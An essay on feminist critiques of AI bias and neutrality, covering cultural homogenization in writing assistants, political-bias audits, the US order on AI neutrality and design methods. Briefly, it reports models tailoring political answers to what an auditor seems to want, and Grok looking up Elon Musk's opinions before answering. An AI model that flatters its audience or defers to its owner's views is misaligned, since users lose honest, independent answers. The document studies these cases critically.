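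The researchers also measured how similar the texts were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between an Indian text and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. Indian writers moved towards unassisted American writing about twice as far as Americans moved towards unassisted Indian writing, though both effects were small.

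*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) challenges this measure, although Agarwal and colleagues say their texts were of similar length. A separate problem is that they treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent evidence, when the pairs came from only 118 people and each text appeared in dozens of pairs. The difference is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the study's statistics imply.

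The direction of the change may have another explanation. Americans who received suggestions also wrote more like each other, so perhaps everyone was moving towards the model's own style and Americans were already closer to it. Repeating the experiment with a model trained mostly on Indian text would help separate the two explanations.

The evidence that the suggestions changed people's stated preferences is much weaker. Three Indian writers chose sushi with the suggestions, and none did without them. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 out of 24 Indian writers without suggestions and 5 out of 36 with them, nearly the same proportion. The descriptions changed more noticeably. In the published examples, a writer without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while one with suggestions described gifts, family gatherings and warmth, which are true of Diwali but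 mostly apply to Christmas too.

With the assistant, Indian writers also finished 35 per cent faster and Americans 30 per cent faster, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers argue that Indians had to work harder for this benefit, partly because they edited suggestions in 63.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 59.4 per cent for Americans. They called this gap significant after a test on 100 random resamples of the same data. Drawing more resamples would make almost any gap look significant, so this part of the argument is unconvincing. Indian writers did gain less speed from each suggestion they accepted, but they accepted 25 per cent of suggestions, while Americans accepted 19 per cent.

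Indian writers normally repeated words more than Americans did, but the difference disappeared when both used AI suggestions. A teacher might call that an improvement, while Agarwal and colleagues count it as the loss of a distinctive style. The measurement can't show which judgment is right, because that depends on the standard used. A later paper, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), extends the question to emails drafted entirely by a model. The stakes are higher in an email to a boss than in a paragraph about lunch, because the recipient may read a change of tone as a change in the relationship.

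### Paying Johan and Johanna

Users bring their own norms to AI systems. Researchers at the University of Limerick had 189 people do office tasks in virtual reality with several AI assistants, and gave them real money to divide between themselves and the assistant. The assistants included a text chatbot, a faceless desk robot, and human-looking assistants that sat beside the participant, as a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna.

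Participants paid the AI assistant Johanna about 10 per cent less than her male counterpart, Johan, for the same work. Landymore (2026), in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, reports that she received 10.25 per cent less, while Bhutia (2026), in *AI Gender Bias*, reports that he received 10.25 per cent more, which would make her pay 9.3 per cent lower. Participants also found Johan more human-like. They said they didn't care about the assistant's gender and preferred assistants that were clearly machines, but they paid the human-looking ones more.

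Both assistants ran on the same technology, so the model can't have produced the gap. Participants applied a familiar pattern to a machine, and the designers gave them the opportunity by adding a face and a name. However, the result comes from only one pair of characters, and people may have reacted to another difference between the two faces.

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 participants play a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. Participants were more inclined to exploit partners labelled female and to distrust partners labelled male, and both tendencies were stronger when the partner was also labelled as an AI.

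Earlier research is mixed. Bazazi and colleagues cite evidence that people generally find female bots more human-like than male ones, the opposite of the Limerick result. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025) mentions studies in which customers were more satisfied with female service robots. In Cui and Yasseri's own experiment, people who missed out on an award judged female AI managers especially harshly. A possible explanation is that people like a female machine when it serves them and resent it when it has authority, which is a common complaint about how people treat women. But these experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

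### Which versions of the critique survive

The claim that AI models always favour the dominant group is false. In Rozado's fair test, 22 models preferred women's names, and Google's image generator produced soldiers who weren't white. A critic could reply that such results are only for public relations, and that the models still have an underlying preference for men or white people. That may be true of some models. But a critic who counts a preference for men as evidence and explains away a preference for women is no longer testing the claim.

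The pictures of workers, the dialect experiment and the suggestions of pizza and Christmas are good evidence that models often favour dominant groups. How often they do so is unknown, because researchers choose situations in which they expect to find a gap between groups, and studies that find one are more likely to reach the news. A fair estimate would need a random sample of what people ask models to do, and many of those requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet, may show no gap.

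The claim that models always carry some group's norm is harder to test. A model that continues the story about the bear must write "he", "she", "they" or "it", or repeat "the bear", and each of these is a default of some kind. Every model that answers therefore carries some norm, but this follows from the task itself, so no experiment could count against it.

Not all of these norms clearly belong to a particular group. Sushi and Christmas came from a default that suited Americans better than Indians. The village festival doesn't obviously belong to anyone, and the ban on sexual content seems to reflect a company's caution more than the taste of any section of the public. A critic of a particular product can still make a testable claim by saying which norm it carries, whom that norm fits and who has to correct it.

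## Whether an AI model can be neutral

Whatever a model writes about the bear will reflect some norm. Companies still describe their models as neutral, and the United States government now requires the models it buys to be neutral. Both may mean something more modest than having no norms at all. Writers who disagree about this often ask where a model's point of view is located, and they have given three answers: nowhere, everywhere and somewhere.

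### Nowhere: the companies' tests

According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, AI companies answer "nowhere" by presenting their models as even-handed tools with no views of their own, apart from some bias that engineers can reduce. The companies claim less than that in their published tests. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of these tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2025.

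OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It scored the answers for faults such as covering only one side, refusing to engage, stoking the user's anger, or presenting political opinions as the model's own. It then estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. But people mostly use ChatGPT for things like recipes and code, so this figure is weak evidence about the answers in which politics comes up.

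Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of matching requests from opposite sides of American politics, such as requests for essays defending each party's health policy. One of its Claude models graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 94 per cent of the pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97 and Meta's Llama 4 on 66. Anthropic has a conflict of interest in using its own model as the grader, though it also checked the grades against those of an OpenAI model, and Gemini scored higher than Claude.

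OpenAI's test therefore checks whether a model voices opinions of its own, but neither test is designed to establish whose norms shaped the model's answers. Both mostly measure how fairly it behaves when people ask about politics, which is a narrower question that researchers can answer.

### Everywhere: Neuman's argument

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) starts from a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked people to imagine choosing the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion, so that nobody could favour their own group. But a rich person who imagines this has still lived as a rich person. A model has never been rich or poor, and it has learned from texts by and about rich and poor people. Neuman suggests that a model might approach the impartiality Rawls wanted by accumulating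 identities instead of subtracting them, and he calls the result a "view from everywhere".

Neuman cautions that a model that sounds impartial might be reasoning as Rawls hoped, but it might also be averaging its training data, repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or using the inclusive language that raters rewarded. To distinguish these explanations, he proposes telling a model that it is an employer, then a worker, and then that it doesn't know which it will be, and checking whether its judgement of the same policy changes. Other tests would use invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar political arguments. The draft describes these tests but reports no results, so the view from everywhere remains a hypothesis.

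Haraway called the claim to see equally from everywhere a version of the god trick, and her criticism is easy to apply to a corpus like C4, which has so few Nigerian pages. Neuman largely accepts this criticism. He warns against imagining the corpus as trillions of equally weighted votes, and says that changing the weights is "itself an act of political philosophy".

Even a perfectly balanced corpus would leave a further difficulty. Suppose a society has three groups of equal size. One policy would leave them with welfare of 10, 10 and 4, and another would give each group 7. Neuman cites the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that a person with an equal chance of being anyone, and who wants the highest expected welfare, will go by the average. That person would choose the unequal policy, because its average is 8 rather than 7. Rawls gave priority to the worst-off, so he would choose the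 equal policy, under which the worst-off have 7 rather than 4. The two choosers disagree even though neither knows who they are. A model without an identity would also need a principle for choosing, and its makers or its corpus would have to supply one.

Neuman wants models to advise people, not decide for them. He argues that a government can't consult a community by asking a model what its members would say, a practice he calls "technocratic ventriloquism". This puts him closer to his feminist critics than the phrase "view from everywhere" suggests.

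### Somewhere: position in layers

In reply to Neuman, Murray-Rust and colleagues call an AI model "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". They argue that even if human writing contained every point of view, no company trains a model on all of it. A model learns from one corpus and one group of raters, and it follows one company's specification and the instructions of whoever built the product.

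Their layered account, which runs from the corpus to the live conversation, distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse. These are the position of the people who made each layer, the behaviour those people intended, and the behaviour that resulted, called the "enacted position".

The corpus layer shows why the separation helps. The makers of C4 worked for a large American company and needed a great deal of English text. To understand their position, a researcher would ask how they obtained the text, which legal risks they wanted to avoid, and why they chose a blocklist written for another purpose. They wanted clean text without offensive material, but their filter removed a far larger share of the African American English than of the White-aligned English. A critic who looked only at their intentions would have missed this. Murray-Rust and colleagues write that the filter stripped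 this dialect out, which is too strong, since more than half of the pages in it survived.

Their contrasting example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that builds models of the Māori language. The Māori community governs the corpus as *taonga*, or treasure, under its own licence, so anyone can find out whose purposes the corpus serves. A researcher would still have to test the models to learn whether they behave as the community intended.

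Each layer also inherits what lies below it, and later layers are often meant to hide this older material. When they don't fully hide it, the older material shows through, which Murray-Rust and colleagues call a "rupture". The dialect experiment fits this description well, since training with human feedback had covered up old associations without removing them. Murray-Rust and colleagues use "collapse" for a different failure, in which people can no longer tell from an answer what position it came from. One of their examples is a model that agrees with whatever each user seems to believe.

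Companies state their intentions at nearly every layer, usually in terms of neutrality, while outsiders do most of the research into what models actually do. Most of the disclosed information about the people involved concerns annotators and users, who have the least power. Readers can sometimes learn the age and nationality of the people who rated a model's answers, but rarely anything comparable about the people who wrote the guidelines.

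This is the most useful of the three accounts for finding the source of a problem. One weakness as a theory is that almost any test result will fit it. If a model's answers stay the same, a lower layer explains them, and if they change, a higher layer does. It also doesn't establish which positions are unjust.

### From situated knowledge to "no model is neutral"

Critics often move quickly from Haraway's thesis to the claim that no model is neutral. Written out, the argument needs several steps:

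1. People describe the social world from particular positions, and every description selects some things and leaves out others.
2. A model's answers depend on such descriptions, and on further selections by engineers, raters and the companies that build products with it.
3. If those people had made other reasonable selections, the answers would have been different.
4. A model is neutral only if its answers don't depend on selections of this kind.
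5. Therefore no model is neutral.

The first premise is true of descriptions of society but not of arithmetic. There is plenty of evidence for the second. The third holds for some requests, such as the request for a picture of "a person", for which one image generator produced a man and the other a woman. But any competent model will fix the same spreadsheet error in much the same way. The argument therefore applies to fewer answers than its conclusion implies.

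The main problem is premise 4, because no judge, encyclopedia or newspaper could meet its definition of neutrality. If nothing can be neutral in this sense, the conclusion is not a criticism of any particular model, and a company can accept it without changing anything. People who call a judge neutral usually mean that the judge doesn't favour one party over another in the case. Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that people use "bias" without saying what it is relative to, and "neutral" similarly leaves unstated which parties or positions it is between.

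### Neutrality as a fair procedure

A football referee comes from a particular place and probably supports a team, but can still be neutral between two other clubs by applying the same rules to both. A defender of the companies can say that a model is also neutral if it applies the same rules to each side. Anthropic tests for this directly with paired requests, and Neuman's proposal to swap the names of groups while keeping their circumstances the same would also test for it.

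This objection defeats premise 4. A model that writes equally strong essays for two parties is neutral between them in a sense that matters to voters, whatever its training data contained.

But somebody has to choose the parties and the question. Suppose a user asks whether mothers of small children should go out to work, and the model gives each side two equally good paragraphs. It has been neutral between the people who say yes and the people who say no, but not towards someone who wonders why nobody is asking about fathers. Neuman cites the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that ideals of impartiality can suppress differences between people and let a dominant group's standpoint pass as universal. The company could deal with this case through another procedure, running the same question with "fathers" in place of "mothers". But somebody first has to think of that test, and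 Longino's conditions for criticism apply to the people who design such tests as much as to scientists.

Equal treatment is also wrong for some questions. A model shouldn't give equal space to the claims that vaccines do and don't cause autism, because the evidence shows that they don't. The company has to decide which questions are open before it can apply a fair procedure to them, and people disagree most fiercely about that decision. For example, many people think the definition of a woman is an open question, while many others think it is settled but disagree about the answer.

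### A position without a speaker

Haraway tied knowledge to responsibility, so someone might object that a model has no position because it can't answer for anything. It has no life to draw on and nothing to lose by being wrong. Murray-Rust and colleagues concede much of this. They list six features of a person's position. Some apply to models fairly well, such as being somewhere in particular and depending on relations with others. The last two, owning a position and risking consequences for it when challenged, do not.

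Murray-Rust and colleagues keep the word "position" because people treat a model's text as if someone were speaking, and often believe it more than they should. Standpoint theorists had used ideas about position to explain why Black women, for example, get too little credit for what they know, and Murray-Rust and colleagues use them to explain why models get too much. They also express concern about applying a concept that marginalised people developed for themselves to corporate technology.

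Their reply works if "position" has a modest meaning. The council's map of unsafe streets can't answer for itself either, but the council can answer for it, and it makes sense to ask whose records it came from. The objection still identifies a risk in their vocabulary, because if people get used to talking about "the model's position", it may sound as though nobody chose that position. Murray-Rust and colleagues place accountability in the whole arrangement of people and software around the model. Suchman knew from Xerox how easily employees of a large firm could use shared responsibility as an excuse, and this may be even easier with a language model, which involves many firms.

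### Positions that move with the prompt

If a model has a position, that position should stay fairly stable while researchers measure it. Bućan and colleagues gave seven models 70 statements from a political questionnaire, ten times under each of 13 conditions, and collected 63,700 answers. In one condition the model got no special instructions. In the others, a system prompt told it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a moderate economic conservative or a hard-line authoritarian. These prompts accounted for about 88 per cent of the variance in answers to economic questions and 93 per cent for social questions, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 per cent of either.

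Murray-Rust and colleagues cite this result as showing that framing explains about 90 per cent of the variance in such tests. The figure is easy to misread, because it depends on how extreme the prompts are. Here are invented scores for two models, where 100 is the far left and 0 the far right:

| | Left-wing persona | No persona | Right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95 | 60 | 10 |
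| Model Y | 85 | 50 | 0 |

Model X is ten points to the left of model Y with every persona, yet the personas account for 98 per cent of the variance (7,300 of the 7,450 total squared distance from the average) and the choice of model for only 2 per cent. If researchers instead drop the personas and reword the questions, X might score 61, 60 and 59, and Y 51, 50 and 49. The models are still ten points apart, but the choice of model now accounts for 97 per cent of the variance.

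Something like this explains a contradiction in the research. Bućan and colleagues cite a study by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording, and found that the model accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their own high figure for personas is partly a product of the design, since they chose personas to cover the whole range of opinion. Their experiment still shows that models will follow persona instructions a long way, which the design did not guarantee.

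It also shows that the models have political leanings by default. Without a persona, all seven were on the progressive half of the social scale, and all but Grok 4.3 were also on the economic left. Alibaba's Qwen gave the neutral answer 82 per cent of the time and still ended up in the left-progressive quarter, so a model can give neutral answers to most questions and still lean to one side on the rest. These defaults matter to ordinary users, who seldom write system prompts.

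Even the models' political starting points are uncertain. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models in English, Spanish and French. The models stayed in broadly the same political region across languages, but some shifted enough to change how they compared with one another. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a questionnaire may partly measure what a model infers the questioner wants to hear. If models infer that people who give them political questionnaires are mostly liberal academics, some of their measured leaning comes from adapting their answers to that audience. Johnson concludes that a prompt helps produce the values a researcher then measures, and recommends reporting the full spread of a model's answers instead of a single verdict.

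So the objection counts against statements such as "this model is left-wing", unless they specify the language, the instructions and the date. It weakens the layered account less, because in that account the system prompt is already one source of the model's position. For users, the company that writes the system prompt may therefore matter more than the company that trained the model.

### The American order on ideological neutrality

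Feminists aren't alone in accusing AI companies of building hidden norms into products they present as neutral. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. It also lists intersectionality among the concepts it objects to.

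Some evidence supports the charge. Google's racially varied images of German soldiers from 1943 were a real failure, and the models in the Bućan study did start on the progressive side. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. In that analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43 per cent of the time, presented both sides 47 per cent of the time, and never gave only the right's view. Dismissing such figures because of who uses them would be judging a claim by its origin.

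The figures do not refute the feminist critique either. The same model can give progressive answers to political questions and still treat one group's life as the default. The assistant that suggested Christmas to Indian writers might well have praised cultural diversity if asked. Questionnaires measure stated opinions, while much of the feminist evidence concerns what models do when nobody has asked for an opinion.

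The order and the critique differ most over intention. Under the order, developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgements. A model that always suggests that mothers cook the Sunday roast complies, because no engineer chose that pattern, but a company that noticed the pattern and deliberately corrected it might not. The order therefore treats what a model learns from its corpus as neutral and only the changes people make afterwards as potentially political, whereas feminist critics look for politics in the corpus as well.

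Surprisingly, the order and the critics agree on one point, disclosure. The order allows such judgements if the user's prompt calls for them or if they are "readily accessible to the end user", so it tolerates a position that users can see. In the instructions for carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to obtain basic documents about any model they buy, and allowed them to request the system prompts and the results of bias tests. Critics have wanted this kind of information for years. Vought also repeated the order's rule on neutrality but left out the words "such as DEI".

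That memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) wrote to its purchasing staff about enforcing the principles. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, then weakened its standard contract clause. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that the agency cut the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause and now asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that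 she didn't know exactly what that meant. The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon issued template contract language and reminded its buyers that compliance is mandatory.

McSherry's complaint is the same one critics make about "bias". The order sets no standard of neutrality that people on both sides could apply, so officials will have to supply one. Because a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract, those officials will have a good deal of power over what counts as normal.

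### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. The model could search the web and X, the social network Musk controls, and it showed users a summary of its steps. Within days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, then answered "Israel". It behaved differently when Willison asked which side "one" should support.

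The system prompt, which users had obtained, instructed the model to look for sources representing all parties and contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model had connected being Grok with xAI, which built it, and xAI with Musk, who owned it. xAI similarly said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and had looked for what xAI or Musk thought in order to align itself with the company.

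Murray-Rust and colleagues' three-part distinction fits this case closely. Musk, the owner, had well-known opinions, the system prompt instructed the model to give a range of views, and the model behaved in a way that nobody had written down. Without the distinction, people would probably have argued only about whether Musk had ordered that behavior.

Unusually for a model, Grok's position was visible, but Haraway also requires that somebody can be made to defend it. Grok couldn't defend its use of Musk's posts as a source, and Musk had written them for his followers and hadn't offered them as the basis for a product's answers. xAI published an explanation and a new instruction within days, which is more than many companies do. But it alone decided what the problem was and when it was solved, and users who disagreed could do little except complain, often on X.

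Under the new instruction, Grok was to base its answers on its own independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. This ended an embarrassing reliance on those beliefs, but it also removed the one source users had been able to identify. Grok would still draw on its training data, the ratings used to train it and whatever it found in a search, and it would now describe the result as its own view.

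## Design methods that make a tool's position visible

xAI changed Grok's instructions after users had noticed the model looking up its owner's opinions. Designers can look for such problems earlier, while they are deciding what a tool is for, labelling its data and laying out its screens. Suppose the makers of the email assistant that suggested "Mum made her famous roast while Dad set the table" decide to rebuild it this way. They can do most of the work inside their own company, though projects run with affected groups can go further.

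### Deciding what the tool is for

Goda Klumbytė and Claude Draude of the University of Kassel developed exercises for this stage with Alex Taylor of City, University of London. *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) describes workshops in 2021 where participants designed imaginary machine-learning systems using four concepts from feminist theory, one a day. The University of Kassel's *CritML Workshop at CHItaly 2021* outlines a four-hour version in which small groups would choose one concept, decide how it could change a flowchart of the usual design process, and try it on an invented system.

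Situating means working out where one's knowledge comes from. Participants examined the standpoint of their discipline and their personal practice, and asked which communities they felt accountable to. Engineers working on the email assistant might name their manager and the paying customers, but could easily forget the people who receive the emails, who never chose the product.

A figuration is a character or image that carries ideas about power and history, such as Haraway's cyborg, part human and part machine. Designers look for the figures behind the system they are building, or invent others. The email product already has one in the word "assistant". In *Beyond the Command*, Wagman and Parks (2021) show that such a figure can carry ideas about gender and work. When someone says "Alexa, tell me the weather!", a feminine voice instantly performs the kind of clerical work that employers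 long gave to women. Wagman and Parks want designers to experiment with machines that don't imitate people, and with relationships in which person and machine shape each other.

They haven't tested the idea. Their further suggestion that a machine could be a person's equal is of little use in designing an email program, since ignoring the program does it no wrong. But the figure a team imagines does affect the design. A team that imagines a secretary finishing the boss's sentences will probably build autocomplete, while a team that imagines a friend who wants to hear about Sunday's meal might have the software ask who cooked.

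The feminist theorist Karen Barad used "diffraction", the physics term for how waves spread and overlap after meeting an obstacle, to mean reading one body of thought through another. Workshop participants used this method to trace connections between their imaginary systems and the surrounding institutions, technical traditions and cultural norms. The email team could read its measure of success, the share of suggestions that users accept, through feminist research on housework, work that economists left out of national income. Similarly, if a user accepts the roast suggestion to save typing and then changes "Mum" to "Gran", the measure counts the suggestion as a success but leaves out the work of making the change.

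Critical fabulation comes from the historian Saidiya Hartman, who used it to write about enslaved people whose voices the archives of the Atlantic slave trade exclude. Participants wrote and analysed stories from several perspectives, which counters designers' habit of treating themselves as the typical user. Someone on the email team could write as the user whose mother died last year, up to the moment when the grey text appears. But the team, unlike Hartman, can ask the people it is writing about, and an invented story may only repeat what its members already believe about grief.

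According to Klumbytė and colleagues, the workshops encouraged participants to move from discussing fairness to discussing justice. The email team might then ask whether software should finish people's sentences about their families at all, as well as whether every group gets equally good suggestions. But the organisers had invited participants to align themselves with intersectional feminism, so a change in the conversation is unsurprising. The researchers don't report how many people took part or compare the designs with any made without the exercises. Murray-Rust, Lupetti and colleagues (2023) used nine other exercises about AI in an interaction design course with 100 students. This suggests that a large class can use such methods, but not that a product team with a deadline could.

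In an outside review, *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, Turcios, Smith and colleagues (2025) were less satisfied with the workshops. They found that the workshops and two other projects each matched some of the Black feminist scholarship behind intersectionality but departed from it elsewhere. They also want projects to apply intersectionality throughout data collection, preparation and analysis, which a workshop on imaginary systems can't do.

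The exercises take only an afternoon to a few days, and they require someone who can explain the concepts to engineers. In *Feminist Machine Learning*, due in paperback on 22 December 2026, Klumbytė applies feminist ideas to particular algorithms, such as linear regression and decision trees.

### Which principles a team can test

After a workshop, a team may have good intentions but no way to tell whether it has kept to them. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) restate the seven principles of their 2020 book and suggest two more, on the environment and consent. Much of the paper concerns capitalism, war and regulation, which no design team controls, and the principles come without pass-or-fail tests. The checks below are one way to turn the principles into instructions for the email team.

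| Principle | A check on the email assistant | Can the team fail it? |
|---|---|---|
| Examine power | Compare how often different groups of users have to correct a suggestion | Yes, once it sets a limit |
| Challenge power | Ask whether the tool should exist | Not clearly |
| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Look for anything that stores or guesses a user's gender | Yes |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Ask what an unwelcome suggestion feels like | Not clearly |
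| Embrace pluralism | See whether people outside the team shaped the purpose before engineers began building | Yes |
| Consider context | See whether the corpus and labels have documentation | Yes |
| Make labour visible | Publish who labelled the data and what they earned | Yes |
| Environment (proposed) | Measure electricity and water per thousand suggestions | Yes, once it sets a limit |
| Consent (proposed) | See whether users can withdraw their emails from training | Yes |

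Most of the clearest checks concern records, because an auditor can confirm whether a document exists. The instruction under "Challenge power" to ask, before starting, whether a technical intervention is appropriate at all may be the most important. An auditor can check that a team met to discuss this question, but not whether anyone was willing to drop the project if the answer was no.

The principles can also conflict. If the assistant generates three suggestions instead of one for the sake of pluralism, it will use more electricity. Klein and D'Ignazio cite Google's use of 5.6 billion gallons of water in a year, but a company's total doesn't help a designer decide whether two extra suggestions are worth the extra resources.

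Klein and D'Ignazio mention a model from Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, under which consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. A company that trains its assistant on customers' emails would struggle to make consent reversible. Engineers can delete an email from a dataset, but they can't easily remove its effect on a model that has already learned from it. Klein and D'Ignazio also report the criticism that consent focuses too much on individuals. For example, a customer's email about Sunday dinner may also describe a grandmother who hasn't been asked for her consent.

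*Automating Sexual Injustice* (Bhardwaj, 2026) sets tests for proposed sex robot designs based on situated knowledge. Bhardwaj argues that sex robot makers have modelled women's responses on pornography. One test measures the share of scripted responses that come from peer-reviewed research, and another checks whether users know more about female physiology afterwards. Under the clearest test, a design fails if the user can override the robot's simulated refusal.

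Bhardwaj reports no results from these tests, but the rule about refusal is a good model because it defines failure in advance. The email team could likewise count the design as a failure if a user deletes a suggestion about her mother and the assistant offers another the next day.

### Documenting the data

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data in 2018. A data statement records why someone chose the texts, which variety of a language they contain, who wrote them, who labelled them, and in what circumstances. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets of any kind, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with specification sheets. A datasheet explains why a dataset exists, how its makers collected and cleaned it, and what it should not be used for. Klein and D'Ignazio also recommend model cards, which describe a finished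 model, and methods that archivists use to document collections.

In a data statement for the email assistant, the team might report that half the web pages came from American servers, that it doesn't know the ages or nationalities of most writers, and that all the raters were under 35. Reporting what it doesn't know is useful because a later team could otherwise assume that somebody had checked.

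There is some evidence that datasheets affect what engineers notice. In an experiment published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 participants a machine-learning task with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the rest. The study was small and examined what people said while they worked, so it doesn't show that datasheets lead engineers to fix the problems they mention.

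Documentation takes skilled time, and Klein and D'Ignazio complain that the field treats such work as unskilled. It also has a technical limit, because it is hard to trace a particular neural network output back to its sources. A user can learn from the data statement what went into the assistant, but not why it suggested a roast.

A more serious objection, and often a correct one, is that disclosure doesn't shift power. The company could publish its data statement and sell the same product, and an employee whose firm has bought the assistant can't switch to another. But the companies named in the first *Gender Shades* audit released better versions, so disclosure can work when outsiders compare products in public and customers have a choice. Because a datasheet alone is mainly useful to people who already have some power, the team inside a company can also write down, before testing, which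 result would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it.

### Labels that keep the labeller's reasons

People also need to rate the rebuilt assistant's suggestions. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues proposed that labellers record which parts of their background shaped a judgement. A rater in Leeds might choose the sentence about a roast over "Gran cooked enough for ten" and note that it sounds like home, while a rater in Manila might choose the one about the grandmother for the same reason. The notes would let the team tell whether raters chose a sentence because it was familiar or because they thought it was better written.

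But the notes change nothing by themselves. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer the roast, and that 45 of the 70 and 15 of the other 30 say they chose what was familiar. If the team drops those votes, 25 remain for the roast and 15 for the grandmother. With the usual training method, a penalty strength (β) of 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the odds in favour of the roast become:

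(25/15)¹⁰ ≈ 165 to 1

Without the notes, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1. This is a large numerical improvement, but users would still almost never see the grandmother. The team would do better to use the notes to change the question. It could add a third option, "can't tell without knowing who cooked", and train the assistant to hold back when raters choose it.

Labellers also need to agree on what to take into account. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, held workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news about gender-related violence. The researchers found that they had to consider context but also to "bound" it, or limit how much of it counted. They describe working towards a "tactical consensus", roughly an agreement that is good enough for the task without requiring everyone to see things the same way. The email raters might agree to consider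 what the writer has already typed but not to guess anything from the writer's surname.

This kind of labelling is expensive. If a plain comparison takes 20 seconds and adding a note takes another 40, the same budget buys a third as many ratings. Gao and colleagues had to balance discussion against the emotional burden of the subject. They also wanted to acknowledge people's work materially without reducing the relationship to a transaction. Notes about a rater's background also create a privacy risk, because an employer could read them.

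A simpler check is to ask people who know the material to question the labels. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025), ten information and heritage professionals spent two hours discussing the models' output and the codes researchers had used to mark biased language. The email team could probably do that every few months. To show users who did the labelling, the team might borrow the Kassel group's proposal, described in AI Forensics' *Intersectionality*, to map the hidden labour behind an AI system.

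### When a position statement becomes a ritual

Designers can state their own position as well as ask raters to state theirs. Gao and colleagues do this well by connecting facts about themselves to their decisions. Five of the six had worked together for five years on a project about data on feminicide, the gender-related killing of women. The project uses English, Spanish and Portuguese, so the first workshop did too. Readers can infer whom the workshop was likely to miss, such as journalists who work only in French or an Indigenous language.

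Many positionality statements only list the researchers' gender, race and nationality. Turcios and colleagues repeat a warning that phrases such as "race, class, and gender" can become slogans through overuse, and the same may happen to these lists if every paper includes one. Jukka Savolainen and colleagues made a stronger objection in 2023, arguing that researchers write such statements from the position the statements are supposed to reveal, so they leave out the blind spots they can't see.

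This refutes any claim that a statement makes research trustworthy by itself, but it is a weaker objection to a statement that helps other people find the blind spot. Readers learn where to look from "None of us writes in a dialect that spelling checkers flag, and we didn't test for this until March", but they learn little of use from "We are four men and two women in Dublin". A team could reasonably leave out any fact about itself that has no bearing on a decision, which would also spare people from disclosing a disability or their sexuality as a formality.

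### Showing several answers, or waiting

Even after all this work, a tool can still show the user a single suggestion about Mum in grey text. The simplest change to the interface is to show more than one. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers made its creative writing more varied, but the designer also has to consider how long users take to read the extra suggestions.

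Suppose that typing the rest of the sentence takes six seconds and reading a suggestion takes one. Users read the suggestions in order and accept the first that names the right cook. In a further design, the assistant waits until the user has typed who cooked, then offers a few words and leaves the user to type the dish, which takes four seconds in all. With the same invented mix of households as in the opening example, the times in seconds are:

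| Who cooked | Share of users | No suggestions | One suggestion | Three suggestions | Wait for the cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 60% | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Father | 15% | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
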